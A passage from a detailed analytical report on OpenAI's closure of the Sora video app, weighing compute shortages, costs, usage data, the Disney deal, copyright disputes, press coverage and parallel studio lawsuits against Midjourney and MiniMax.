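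Traube was commenting from outside, and his evidence has simpler explanations. He acknowledges that nobody can invest a billion dollars in new equity very quickly, so three months without a signature need not indicate a dispute. Disney was also planning to invest under its own agreement, at a lower valuation, and had no need to join the later round. Iger was promising Sora videos to investors in February, and the two teams were still meeting in March. None of this suggests that Disney was preparing to leave, although lawyers can be stuck on a contract while other work continues.

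Traube also suggests that OpenAI may have deliberately slowed the paperwork once it thought it might close Sora. This would reverse the explanation, because doubts about Sora would have delayed the agreement. The suggestion fits the Reuters report that OpenAI's executives had been debating Sora's future for some time. But there is no direct evidence for it, and a negotiation that was slow for other reasons would look much the same from outside.

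OpenAI could also afford to lose Disney's $1 billion. According to TheWrap, it had just announced $110 billion of investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Losing a well-known customer and the goodwill of a major studio probably mattered more than the money.

### What became of the partnership

Parts of the agreement didn't need Sora: Disney could still have used ChatGPT in its offices and built products on OpenAI's other models, and ChatGPT could still have drawn Disney's characters in still images. A person familiar with the agreement told TheWrap that the companies were re-evaluating Disney's plans to be a customer, and Reuters reported that they were looking for another way to partner or invest. Altman said OpenAI was "working hard with them", but Jin and Toonkel described the relationship as "effectively dormant" on 29 March. These accounts could both be true if the companies were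 talking but no longer had a project. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no reports of a new agreement.

Disney continued to seek AI partners, and by late March it was in talks with more than a dozen companies, Jin and Toonkel reported. In November it announced a multi-year partnership with the software company Adobe (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). Adobe's Firefly Foundry service will supply models tailored to Disney's characters and visual styles. Disney's theme park designers already use one that turns hand-drawn sketches into finished images. This carries much less risk for Disney than Sora did, because its own staff make the images and can discard bad ones before anyone else sees them.

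Resistance inside Disney continued after Sora closed. In September 2026 the company hired a new technology chief, Karandeep Anand, from Character.ai, a chatbot company to which Disney had sent a cease-and-desist letter a year earlier. D'Amaro asked him to standardise the AI systems that Disney's businesses use. "He's made a bunch of enemies," a person familiar with the company said (Cheng, 2026, *Josh D’Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming*).

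## Figures on use and cost

Shortly before OpenAI closed Sora, fewer than 500,000 people were using it each day, down from a peak of about one million, and it was losing roughly $1 million a day. According to Kotaku, Jin and Toonkel reported these figures in The Wall Street Journal, and their source for the loss was an anonymous person familiar with the matter. OpenAI does not seem to have published its own figures. Most other figures are estimates by market research firms, which cannot see OpenAI's records and sometimes revise their results.

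### What the measures count

Downloads count installations, so they show how many new people wanted to try Sora, not how many kept using it. Someone who couldn't get an invitation and deleted the app counts the same as someone who made videos every day for months. Daily users are the people who open an app on a given day, and monthly users are those who open it at least once in a month. App store rank compares an app with its competitors, mainly by recent downloads, so Sora could fall in rank because other apps were doing well.

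OpenAI does not seem to have released Sora's retention rate, the share of new users who come back after a set period such as 30 days. That would be the best sign of whether people tired of the app, but daily and monthly users together give a rough substitute. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that Sora averaged 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. If fewer than 500,000 opened it on a typical day, the average monthly user opened it on about three days that month. That is very little for a social app, though the figure is only approximate because the two counts may come from different firms. In early December, Sensor Tower found that people spent 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with 90 on TikTok, according to Dailey's *OpenAI’s Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store*.

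Some coverage makes Sora's audience look even smaller than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* and No Film School's *OpenAI’s Sora Was Reportedly Losing Around $1 Million Per Day* omit the word "daily" from the half-million figure, as if it covered everyone who used Sora. Kotaku's version fits Sensor Tower's monthly count much better.

### How downloads and use changed

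The research firm Appfigures estimated Sora's downloads. Broderick and Bumas split the firm's 2025 figures by type of phone in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*. ForkLog's *Sora Downloads Plummet by 32% After Record Launch* gives the January total, and Appfigures estimated about 1.1 million downloads for February.

| Month | iPhone | Android | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
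| October 2025 (with 30 September) | 2.7 million | not yet available | 2.7 million |
| November 2025 | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 3.3 million |
| December 2025 | 1.5 million | 1.7 million | 3.2 million |
| January 2026 | | | 1.2 million |
| February 2026 | | | 1.1 million |

Monthly downloads fell by about 66% from their peak in November to February. The peak came from the Android app, which OpenAI released on 4 November. iPhone downloads peaked in October.

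The December figure is doubtful. ForkLog, which also cites Appfigures, says downloads fell by 32% that month, which would make the total about 2.2 million, not 3.2 million. Appfigures had already revised its iPhone estimates once, according to Digital Watch's *Appfigures revises iOS estimates as Sora’s launch on Android launch leaps ahead*, so ForkLog and the source of the 3.2 million figure may have used different versions of the data. In both versions, the steepest percentage fall came in January.

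Sources also disagree about when the number of daily users peaked. Dailey cites figures from the research firm Similarweb of one million in November and 750,000 in December, while *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* places the peak shortly after the launch. November is more plausible. Only about a million people had downloaded the app in its first five days, and some of them had no invitation, so it could hardly have had a million daily users that early. The date matters because a peak in early October would fit the idea that people left as soon as OpenAI tightened its rules.

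Sora's rank fell further than its use. It reached first place in Apple's US chart within days of the launch. Dailey later found it at number 71 there and at number 108 in Google's store. Asplund (2026) says in *Why Sora failed* that it had left the top 100 by January. These accounts may refer to different days or charts. Rank depends on new downloads, which can fall while existing users stay.

### Two very different cost figures

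In November 2025, Forbes estimated that Sora could be costing OpenAI $15 million a day, or more than $5 billion a year. The daily estimate is 15 times the daily loss Jin and Toonkel reported four months later.

Forbes based its estimate on the cost of one clip. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed that a ten-second clip took about 40 minutes of GPU time, or about ten minutes on four GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Renting a GPU cost just under $2 an hour, so the clip cost about $1.30, according to a Forbes video on Dailymotion. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told Forbes that the estimate seemed reasonable but depended on how often people used the more complex models. OpenAI charged developers $1 for a ten-second clip from the standard model, so $1.30 may be slightly too high for that model unless OpenAI was selling at a loss.

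Dividing each daily figure by $1.30 gives the number of clips it would pay for:

| Daily amount | Clips a day | Clips per user, with 1 million daily users | Clips per user, with 500,000 daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 11.5 million | about 12 | 23 |
| $1 million | 770,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

An average of 12 clips per user per day was possible under OpenAI's initial rules, which let free users make 30 a day and buy ten more for about $4, according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*. But 12 is very high for an average that includes people who only watched. If people spent 13 minutes a day in the app, as Sensor Tower estimated, the average user would have had to start a new clip about once a minute.

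The estimate probably assumed too many users. According to Windows Central, Forbes started from 4.5 million app users, more than four times Similarweb's peak for daily users. At 11.5 million clips a day, that is a modest 2.6 or so per person, but most of those people weren't opening the app every day.

A loss also differs from a cost because revenue has been subtracted from it, so Sora must have cost more than $1 million a day if it brought in any money. But revenue can't explain the gap between the two figures, because Sora would have needed $14 million of it a day. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* says Sora made only $1.4 million in total. This may leave out most of the money, since *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says most of Sora's revenue came from people who paid $20 or $200 a month for ChatGPT. Even so, $14 million a day would be about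 a fifth of the $25 billion in annualised revenue that Asplund's firm, Sacra, estimated for all of OpenAI in February 2026.

The $1 million daily loss fits the usage data much better. At $1.30 a clip, it implies about one and a half clips a day for each of 500,000 users, a believable average for an app in which many people only scrolled. But the figure comes from one anonymous person, and it is unclear what that person counted. ChatGPT subscriptions cover the chatbot as well as videos, so OpenAI would have had to decide how much of the fee to credit to Sora. The loss might also include salaries or the cost of training new models, in which case the clips cost less than $1 million a day.

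The dates may explain some of the difference. Forbes was writing close to Sora's peak, and OpenAI later cut the free allowance to about five clips a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The $15 million estimate may therefore have been more accurate in November than in March. After the closure, PetaPixel nevertheless gave it as Sora's running cost, and Asplund repeated it in April, alongside an estimate of about five million monthly users. Neither mentioned that the $15 million figure was a rough calculation from the previous autumn.

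At $1 million a day, Sora would have lost about $365 million in a year, or roughly 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue on Sacra's estimate. OpenAI could have afforded that, but if it was short of compute, the number of chips Sora used may have been a bigger problem. On Mathivanan's assumptions, generating 770,000 clips a day would keep about 21,000 GPUs busy day and night, and OpenAI would have needed more at peak times.

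Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, wrote on 30 October that its "economics are currently completely unsustainable" and warned that free use would have to shrink. Sora was still popular at the time.

### Did the restrictions drive people away?

The copyright restrictions probably drove away some early users. Famous characters were a large part of the app's appeal in its first week, and Dailey thinks the weak guardrails helped it spread. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media reported that people were struggling to generate anything without getting an error message about a violation. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Sora Is in Serious Trouble*, quotes a Reddit user who called the app "completely boring and useless with these copyright restrictions".

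Sora's popularity on other websites also peaked early. Broderick and Bumas found that accounts reposting Sora videos did best in the first week or two, and that one popular Instagram account stopped posting after a few weeks. Only 20 YouTube videos tagged as Sora reached a million views in the first half of December. The timing fits the restrictions well, but it would also fit the novelty wearing off.

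TheWrap connects the two explanations, saying the videos became "more of a gimmick that was wearing thin" with the protections in place. But it also says the hype was already subsiding when OpenAI promised the protections. If so, the protections may have sped up a decline that had other causes.

Downloads peaked in November, after OpenAI changed its rule on characters in early October. This is the main argument against the view that the change drove users away, but it is weaker than it looks because much else changed in November. Digital Watch says that the Android app had 470,000 installations on its first day across seven countries, about 296,000 of them in the US, and that OpenAI had also dropped invitations in its main markets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025) says instead that the Android app began by invitation only. Either way, many people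 could try Sora for the first time in November, and their arrival could have hidden the departure of people who had joined in October for the characters.

Counting only iPhone downloads avoids the Android problem. People downloaded the iPhone app about 200,000 times a day in its first five days, then about 63,000 times a day for the rest of October. The new filters arrived just as the launch rush was ending, so it is unclear whether they contributed to the drop. The rate stayed at about 63,000 a day in November and fell to about 48,000 in December. If the restrictions had badly damaged the app's appeal to new users, downloads should have fallen in November, although looser invitation rules may have kept them up.

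The timing of the January fall is also evidence that the restrictions were not the main cause. The fall came about three months after OpenAI tightened the rules on characters, and there seem to be no reports of a similar tightening in January. Sora's reputation for refusing everything might have discouraged people from downloading it, but that reputation was already well established in October.

OpenAI's limits on free videos may also have contributed to the decline, since a user who can make five clips a day has less reason to open the app than one who can make 30. OpenAI would have lost these users because of its costs, not because of rights holders.

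Some users also alleged that OpenAI had quietly lowered the quality of the videos so that its computers could cope with demand, according to EOSHD, a filmmaking site. This is hard to check from outside, but lower quality would be another reason why people might have been disappointed with Sora after its first days.

Another explanation is that users got bored. Gizmodo says that the thrill of putting yourself and your friends into videos faded, and that the app never became a daily habit for its first users. Broderick and Bumas see the same pattern in other AI products, where the initial curiosity fades and mostly enthusiasts and trolls remain. Sensor Tower's figure of 13 minutes a day and the low ratio of daily to monthly users support this explanation. But they don't rule out an effect from the restrictions, because people also spend less time in an app that keeps refusing their requests.

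Store ratings do little to separate these causes. Tangermann reported an average of 2.9 stars just over a week after the launch and took it as a sign of frustration with censorship. BGR's *OpenAI's Sora App Is A Massive Hit* found 2.8 stars and blamed the invitations and an unappealing feed as well as the restrictions. Some of the one-star reviews could easily have come from people who downloaded the app and couldn't get in.

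Shen and colleagues' study of user comments gives more direct evidence of what people disliked. Some commenters said that Sora had refused an innocent video, that it blocked things it had allowed the day before, or that they had no way to appeal. The researchers concluded that many of these users accepted moderation but wanted it to be clear and consistent. Other commenters complained that the people replying to them seemed to be bots, which would make a social app feel empty even if it allowed every character. The study covered only people who were still commenting, in English, so it can't show why others had left.

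Even a good survey might not be able to separate users who left because of refusals from those who left because of boredom. The Reddit user whom Tangermann quotes was bored because of the copyright restrictions, and could truthfully have chosen either as the main reason for leaving.

The restrictions probably drove away some of Sora's first users, but the publicly available figures don't show that the restrictions caused most of the decline. Winning those users back would also have been expensive, because a million daily users making an average of one and a half clips each would have cost about $2 million a day. OpenAI might have accepted that cost if it expected enough revenue from new subscribers to cover it.

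OpenAI could use its own records to test how the restrictions affected use. It would need to compare the number of daily users before and after the new character filters in early October, the pause on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the stricter guardrails that followed Bryan Cranston's complaint. It would also have to separate the figures by country, type of phone and the week users joined, so that new users didn't hide the loss of existing ones.

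Comparing individual users would be even more informative. People who asked for Pikachu and were refused may have been less committed to the app from the start, so their leaving would prove little. A fairer comparison would be between people whose harmless requests the filters blocked by mistake and people who joined in the same week and made similar requests successfully. If the first group left sooner, the refusals themselves were driving people away.

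## Explanations from OpenAI and from insiders

OpenAI attributed the closure mainly to its need for compute. It does not seem to have named copyright or likeness as a reason in any public statement. People who spoke to reporters anonymously gave much the same explanation, with more detail about money and competition from Anthropic.

### What OpenAI said in March

OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March in a short post from Sora's account on X. The company thanked users, told them that what they had made "mattered" and promised to explain how they could save it, but gave no reason for the closure. AP (2026) quoted the post that evening and offered no reason either.

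*Why OpenAI killed Sora*, an article for The Verge (Field, 2026), reports that OpenAI later edited the post. Reuters quoted the company as saying goodbye "to Sora", while PetaPixel's copy has "to the Sora app", so this was probably the change. Field thinks OpenAI may have wanted to leave room for further research with the technology. OpenAI has since added a notice to its launch page saying only that the product is no longer available.

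Kayla Wood, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Field that "as we focus and compute demand grows", the Sora team would continue its research on world simulation for robotics. (A world simulation model learns to predict how objects move and interact, which could help a robot plan its actions.) Information Age received the same words, so OpenAI had evidently prepared them. Wood mentioned compute but did not explicitly say that a shortage had caused the closure. A spokeswoman was more direct in a statement to Jin and Toonkel for their Wall Street Journal article of 29 March, saying that OpenAI was assigning compute to where it produced the most long-term economic value.

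The plan to continue the research is slight evidence against the idea that OpenAI was worried about Sora's training data. Field thinks the robotics work may well use the model behind Sora. If OpenAI had feared lawsuits over the videos it copied for training, it would have had a reason to stop using that model. But a model used only by researchers attracts less attention than a public app, and OpenAI might have considered that enough.

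OpenAI told its staff of the closure at a meeting that Tuesday. Jin and Toonkel report that Altman wrote in a note that he was encouraged by their willingness to make "difficult trade-offs" for the good of the company. According to Axios, he also handed supervision of the safety and security teams to other executives so that he could spend more time raising money and securing data centres.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had warned staff about cuts in the week before the closure, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. Field reports that she told them the company could not "miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests" and had to get productivity right, especially for businesses.

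Simo had sounded much happier with Sora in early February. In *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, an issue of the newsletter Sources, Heath (2026) recalls that she discussed it at length on a podcast and said the company was "excited about what we're seeing". Executives praise their products in public even when they have doubts, so she may not have changed her mind as much as it seems. If she did, the known legal events of those weeks don't explain it, because the main one was the Cameo injunction, over a name OpenAI had already dropped. Commercial pressure is a better explanation, since Jin and Toonkel describe OpenAI falling further behind Anthropic in this period.

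On the day of Sora's closure, OpenAI also retreated from handling purchases for shoppers, according to Axios. Field says it had reportedly given lower priority to an "adult mode" for sexual conversations in ChatGPT. The adult mode carried an obvious risk to the company's image, but shopping carried much less, and neither project had caused a dispute with film studios. OpenAI was cutting back consumer products that had nothing to do with copyright, so it could have cut Sora for the same reasons.

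### Later interviews

Altman gave his first interview about the closure to the journalist Laurie Segall, who released it on her podcast *Mostly Human* on 2 April. "It's always about compute," he said, according to TheWrap. He compared the decision to OpenAI's earlier closure of several projects that were working well, including robotics, to concentrate its chips and researchers on its language model GPT-3. He said he now expected something equally important from the next models and the agents they would power, which he had not foreseen three or six months earlier. TheWrap mentions the complaints from studios, the actors' union and Bryan Cranston as background, but Altman does not refer to them in the remarks it quotes.

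Field reports that executives at OpenAI's developer conference in October, within days of Sora 2's launch, were already worried that a lack of compute would hold the company back. By March, OpenAI had a more attractive use for the chips than Sora, because it had nearly finished Spud and badly wanted to catch up with Anthropic in coding.

Altman also told Segall why OpenAI had doubts about putting Sora into ChatGPT. The company realised that this would create incentives and lead to "decisions to win that we just didn't want to make", according to iHeartMedia's press release, *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026). He probably meant that video products compete by keeping people watching, but his words could also cover letting users generate famous characters and faces, which had attracted people to Sora in its first week. This seems to be the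 closest Altman came to discussing the disputes, and he was talking about a feature that OpenAI never released.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, joined Altman on another podcast, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, which lists "Why Sora got cut" among its topics. *OpenAI Founders Podcast* (Jeff, 2026), a post on the blog of the software company Epsilla, summarises Brockman's answer. According to the post, he said that Sora's model was separate from the GPT models and that creative video did not fit the products OpenAI wanted to deliver over the next three to 12 months. Epsilla sells tools for AI agents and promotes them at the end of the post, so Jeff may have exaggerated how much Brockman talked about agents. But the point about separate models agrees with Jin and Toonkel, who report that some OpenAI researchers questioned Sora's share of the chips partly because video work did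 not benefit the language models.

The chip shortage is a good explanation for why OpenAI cut Sora rather than something else. A better language model improves ChatGPT, the coding tools and the business products, whereas a better Sora improved only Sora and perhaps, some years later, robots. Even if no studio had complained, Sora would have been an obvious project to give up when chips ran short.

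By July, Altman was blaming himself for OpenAI's compute shortage. He said the company had "badly undershot" because he "got psyched out by the financial markets" (Podcast Alpha, 2026, *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*). He also said that Sora "would have been super successful" and that OpenAI had given it up to free compute for coding.

That claim is hard to reconcile with the app's loss of half its daily users. Perhaps Altman was thinking of what Sora could have become inside ChatGPT. He also had a reason to present the decision well. OpenAI had disclosed in June that it had confidentially filed documents for a possible stock market listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Investors would rather hear that he gave up a promising product for a better one than that the product was failing.

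### Why OpenAI might have kept quiet about copyright

OpenAI had good reasons not to mention copyright even if it had contributed to the closure. If OpenAI had said it closed Sora because of infringing videos, a studio could have quoted the statement in a lawsuit over those videos. An admission about Sora would also have been awkward in the lawsuits over OpenAI's use of copyrighted text to train language models. The company still hoped to work with Disney and was preparing to go public.

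In the remarks that reporters quoted, neither Altman nor OpenAI's spokespeople mentioned that people were leaving the app or that Sora was losing money. Jin and Toonkel report both, and both almost certainly mattered. A company that left out these problems was very unlikely to volunteer that its lawyers were worried, so OpenAI's silence on copyright is very weak evidence that copyright was irrelevant.

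Compute may still have been a real reason for the closure. OpenAI could also be sued for misleading investors, so it had an incentive to give a true reason, even if it left others out. Its explanation agrees with what people said when they were not speaking for the company.

### What insiders told reporters

The most useful inside reporting comes from the Reuters story in BusinessWorld, the Journal article by Jin and Toonkel, Heath's newsletter and Field's article. They differ in how much they disclose about their sources.

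| Claim | Reported by | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Executives had debated Sora's fate for some time | Reuters, in BusinessWorld | None |
| Sora left other teams short of compute | Reuters, in BusinessWorld | One person with knowledge of the matter |
| Some Sora staff learned of the closure only that morning | Reuters, in BusinessWorld | Two people |
| OpenAI cancelled a training run because of its cost | Jin and Toonkel | None |
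| Some staff feared for the brand or for safety before the launch | Jin and Toonkel | None |
| OpenAI had trouble getting content deals for Sora | Heath | None |
| Sora had fallen behind competing models | Field | Unnamed industry sources and one named outsider |

Reuters does not say whether the person who described the shortage worked at OpenAI. Jin and Toonkel give no source for their main claim, that OpenAI closed Sora to free chips for the products that would run on Spud. Newspapers often omit sources when several people agree, but a reader can't tell how many did, or whether any of them took part in the decision. Heath was at OpenAI's offices on the day of the announcement. He may have heard the explanation from people who knew, but they may also have been executives who wanted him to repeat it.

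Jin and Toonkel give the fullest account. The Sora team worked apart from the researchers who built the models behind ChatGPT, and was so secretive that some former employees called it a startup within a startup. Researchers elsewhere in the company could see on an internal dashboard how many chips each group had, and Sora's share surprised some of them. By the end of 2025 the app had stopped growing. Money was getting tighter before the planned listing, and executives began to look at Sora more critically.

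The Sora team was about to train a new model for making videos in ChatGPT. Video models cost far more to train than language models because they have to learn how whole moving scenes behave. OpenAI cancelled the training run after working out the cost. It had at first planned to pull back from the app but keep selling video through ChatGPT, then decided to drop Sora altogether.

OpenAI was probably shorter of chips than of cash, since Field reports that it announced another $10 billion from investors on the day of the closure. The cancelled run is important evidence for the compute explanation because OpenAI gave up a model that nobody had used yet, while the complaints about Pikachu or Martin Luther King Jr. concerned videos that users had already made. The company's lawyers could conceivably have objected to the new model's training data, but Jin and Toonkel mention only the cost.

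Field adds that Sora had strong competitors. Trevor Harries-Jones is a board member of the Render Network Foundation, a nonprofit whose platform lets people compare AI videos. He told Field that Sora was no longer the best at anything and that users could easily switch to another model. He was guessing at OpenAI's reasons as an outsider, but if he was right about the market, OpenAI would have had to use even more compute to make Sora worth keeping.

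### The content deals that OpenAI could not get

Only Heath suggests that rights holders played a part in the decision to close Sora. He writes that it was hard to see how Sora fitted into the single "super-app" OpenAI was planning, especially when the company had already hit "many brick walls" while seeking content deals.

Heath names no companies and makes the remark in half a sentence, but it is believable because no major studio except Disney seems to have agreed to license characters to Sora. If he is correct, rights holders may have contributed to the closure by refusing to license their characters. Without more licences, Sora could not legally offer many of the characters people most wanted, and it had less chance of earning enough to justify its chips. This is much milder pressure than a lawsuit, and Heath still thinks the main reason for the closure was that OpenAI had better uses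 for the chips.

### Staff who disliked Sora from the start

OpenAI showed the app to employees in late September 2025, shortly before the launch. Jin and Toonkel report that some employees thought a social app built to hold people's attention would hurt the company's brand. Others worried about the safety of letting people make AI videos, even with guardrails.

These worries are the best insider evidence that the disputes contributed to the closure by harming OpenAI's reputation, because they show that people inside the company saw Sora as a risk to its name. But they came before the public complaints from studios and families, and Jin and Toonkel say they concerned social media and safety, not copyright. OpenAI launched the app anyway. The worries could have led to the closure only if the executives who decided on it in March had come to share them, and Jin and Toonkel do not report that.

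Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, announced on 17 April that he was leaving OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). In a farewell note quoted by The Verge, he thanked Altman and others for letting him work on ideas away from the company's "mainline roadmap". He added that concentrating on the most important thing is tempting, but a research lab needs variety to thrive. This sounds like polite disagreement with OpenAI's new priorities. He did not blame rights holders in the quoted passage.

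### How few people knew

OpenAI published its post about Sora's safeguards the day before it announced the closure, when some of Sora's staff did not yet know about it. The post is therefore poor evidence of what the executives thought about Sora's risks that week.

The secrecy also limited what the anonymous sources could reveal. Researchers could see on a dashboard how OpenAI divided its chips, but very few employees would have seen its lawyers' confidential advice. Reporters were therefore more likely to hear about chips than about legal risk, regardless of what the executives had discussed.

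None of the four reports cites anyone who said that fear of a lawsuit influenced the decision, although the copyright and deepfake disputes were among the best-known things about Sora and reporters had every reason to ask about them. Even Sora's critics did not claim to have brought it down. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that fights deceptive AI and deepfakes, complained to Field that things seem to change only for business reasons and not because of real harm.

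Legal risk is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for the closure. It could have been a minor reason that executives considered in private and nobody leaked.

### How the story changed in retelling

Some of the outlets that summarised the Journal article changed what it said about copyright. In their account of the launch, Jin and Toonkel write that loose copyright guardrails led to tasteless videos and that King's estate complained. The estate objected to the use of his likeness, so Jin and Toonkel conflate copyright and likeness disputes. They explain the closure in terms of chips, cost, Anthropic and the listing.

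The Decoder lists "copyright issues" among Sora's troubles, next to the falling number of users. Sora did have these issues, but readers could easily take them for one of the Journal's reasons for the closure. The Decoder also reports "growing internal concerns" that users' low-quality videos could damage the brand. In the Journal's article, some staff worried about the brand before the launch, when the public had not yet made any videos, and Jin and Toonkel do not say that these worries grew. The Decoder also mentions several cancelled training runs, while the Journal reports only one. It does keep the Journal's main point that OpenAI wanted the compute for products that would compete with Anthropic's.

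Futurism changed the Journal's account in the opposite direction. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* says the Journal reported that neither "massive bills" nor legal liability for copyright infringement led OpenAI to kill the app. Jin and Toonkel did not discuss legal liability as a possible reason, so they did not rule it out. They also reported that Sora was losing money and that OpenAI cancelled the training run over its cost, which contradicts Tangermann's claim about the bills.

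Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* also denies that "copyright chaos" or "focus" issues were the cause. But it then quotes Altman saying that OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute and product capacity on its next generation of systems, which is a focus issue.

Some of the confusion may come from the word "liability". Jin and Toonkel write that Sora had "quietly turned into a liability" for OpenAI, then mention the company's tighter focus before its listing. They mean that Sora had become a burden, but readers who have followed the lawsuits against AI companies could easily think they mean legal responsibility.

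News coverage also changed the meaning of Altman's remark about incentives. Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, reports that OpenAI shut the app down to avoid creating addictive features. In the publisher's account, Altman was talking about the plan for ChatGPT, and he gave compute as the reason for the closure. In July he said on the podcast *Relentless* that he had deliberately got addicted to TikTok to learn how it worked while OpenAI was building Sora. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, covered this under a headline claiming that OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason", but the summary below it says that Sora consumed too much compute.

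Headlines also linked the closure to the disputes. AP's headline called Sora an app "that sparked deepfake concerns", which is true but doesn't give a reason for the closure. Euronews published *OpenAI to abruptly close Sora video app following backlash over deepfakes* (2026) a day later. Most readers would take "following" to mean that the backlash caused the closure, although the word strictly gives only the order of events. The article offers no evidence that the backlash was the cause. It also repeats several passages of AP's report almost word for word, so it is not an independent account. Piracy Monitor's *OpenAI to shutter Sora video platform* was more careful and asked in its headline whether the closure was about copyright, piracy or "business realities".

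### Reputation and the stock market listing

Axios makes the best published case that the disputes mattered to OpenAI as it prepared for a stock market listing. Its article on OpenAI's turn towards business customers says the consumer products were creating legal and reputational risk and using a lot of power. It mentions complaints from celebrity estates about Sora, and lawsuits from families who say that relatives harmed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT. Axios argues that closing Sora removed "an entire category of copyright and safety exposure" before the listing.

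Axios cites nobody who said that OpenAI closed Sora to reduce its copyright risk before selling shares, so this explanation is Axios's own analysis. The closure did reduce that risk, but executives may or may not have had this in mind. The benefit was also smaller than Axios suggests, because claims over old videos and training remained. OpenAI also continued to offer image generation in ChatGPT, which raises many of the same questions about characters and faces.

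Field, like Jin and Toonkel, gives a simpler account of the listing's role, in which investors were asking harder questions about money and OpenAI therefore became less willing to use scarce chips on a product that earned little. The disputes could have made OpenAI's choice easier, but none of the reports contains direct evidence that they did.

OpenAI's listing documents may eventually provide some explanation. The company filed them confidentially in June, but any company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publicly disclose its main risks and important lawsuits. The public version could show how seriously OpenAI took copyright claims over its video models, although it is unlikely to reveal what the executives said to each other in March.

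## Comparison with other products and later events

If the disputes led OpenAI to close Sora, similar disputes should tend to end similar products at other companies. Midjourney, MiniMax, ByteDance and Google all faced complaints from film studios about generated characters, but there seem to be no reports that any of them has withdrawn its generator.

Four cases can rule out only a strong version of the claim. If a serious dispute with Hollywood closed a product four times out of five, the chance that all four products would survive would be about one in 600. If it closed only one product in five, all four would survive about 41% of the time. The calculation also treats the companies as alike, but they differ in almost every way that matters here. A dispute might be harmless to a company with plenty of chips but be the deciding factor at one already looking for something to cut.

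### Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a small American company that sells an image generator, in June 2025. The characters in the lawsuit include Darth Vader, Shrek, the Minions and Buzz Lightyear, and the studios alleged that Midjourney had ignored several requests to stop or to install technical protections (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In their complaint, they compared the generator to a vending machine for unauthorised copies. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in September, and the court combined the cases.

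If the allegation is true, Midjourney behaved very differently from OpenAI, which was blocking Disney's best-known characters within days of Sora 2's launch. That may partly explain why Disney sued Midjourney and negotiated with OpenAI.

Midjourney argues fair use and accuses the studios of "unclean hands", meaning that a court should not help plaintiffs who do the same thing themselves. To support this accusation, it requested the studios' internal AI plans, training data and board presentations. On 15 June 2026 magistrate judge Joel Richlin limited the request to information about AI products for consumers, according to *Midjourney demands studios reveal AI use in legal battle* (2026), a Variety article reprinted by Hiru News. Midjourney also requested the prompts that had failed to produce the images in the complaint, which might have shown how hard it was for the studios to generate them.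 The court denied that request, as Tushnet (2026) explains in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*.

As of mid-October, the court had not ruled on Midjourney's argument that the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision defeats the contributory infringement claim. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already used the same strategy successfully. According to Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker*, Disney argues that the court can't throw out the whole claim on this ground because it also alleges vicarious infringement, and that Disney could still win by proving that Midjourney induced its users to infringe.

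In the latest order, on 29 September, Richlin approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) adds that a named person must swear that nothing is missing, and that the studios' lawyers can question that person.

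OpenAI would have had good reason to fear such an order. It has said very little about what it trained Sora on, and a studio that sued over a few clips of Darth Vader could have demanded all of the training data. Handing it over might have been worse for OpenAI than paying statutory damages. Closing Sora did not remove the risk, because a studio can still sue over the old videos and ask for the same data.

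No settlement seems to have been reported. According to the law firm McKool Smith, the schedule required a mediation report by 21 August 2026 and an end to most evidence-gathering by 21 September. The order on training data came eight days after the September deadline, so the schedule has probably slipped.

Midjourney has therefore kept selling its generator through more than a year of litigation. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, told the court that they did not want to "shut down Midjourney's business". They want it to stop copying their films and characters, which is roughly what OpenAI had promised in October 2025. But Midjourney's survival is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under the same pressure, because image generation is Midjourney's main business, while OpenAI could drop Sora and still have ChatGPT.

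### MiniMax

In September 2025, the three studios sued MiniMax, the Shanghai company that had advertised its Hailuo video generator as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". They had first sent a letter documenting the alleged infringements, according to Loeb & Loeb, but MiniMax carried on.

The lawsuit began slowly because MiniMax is in China. Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* reports that specialists told the studios delivering the court papers could take eight to 24 months. In December the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed. A studio suing OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, would not have faced this delay.

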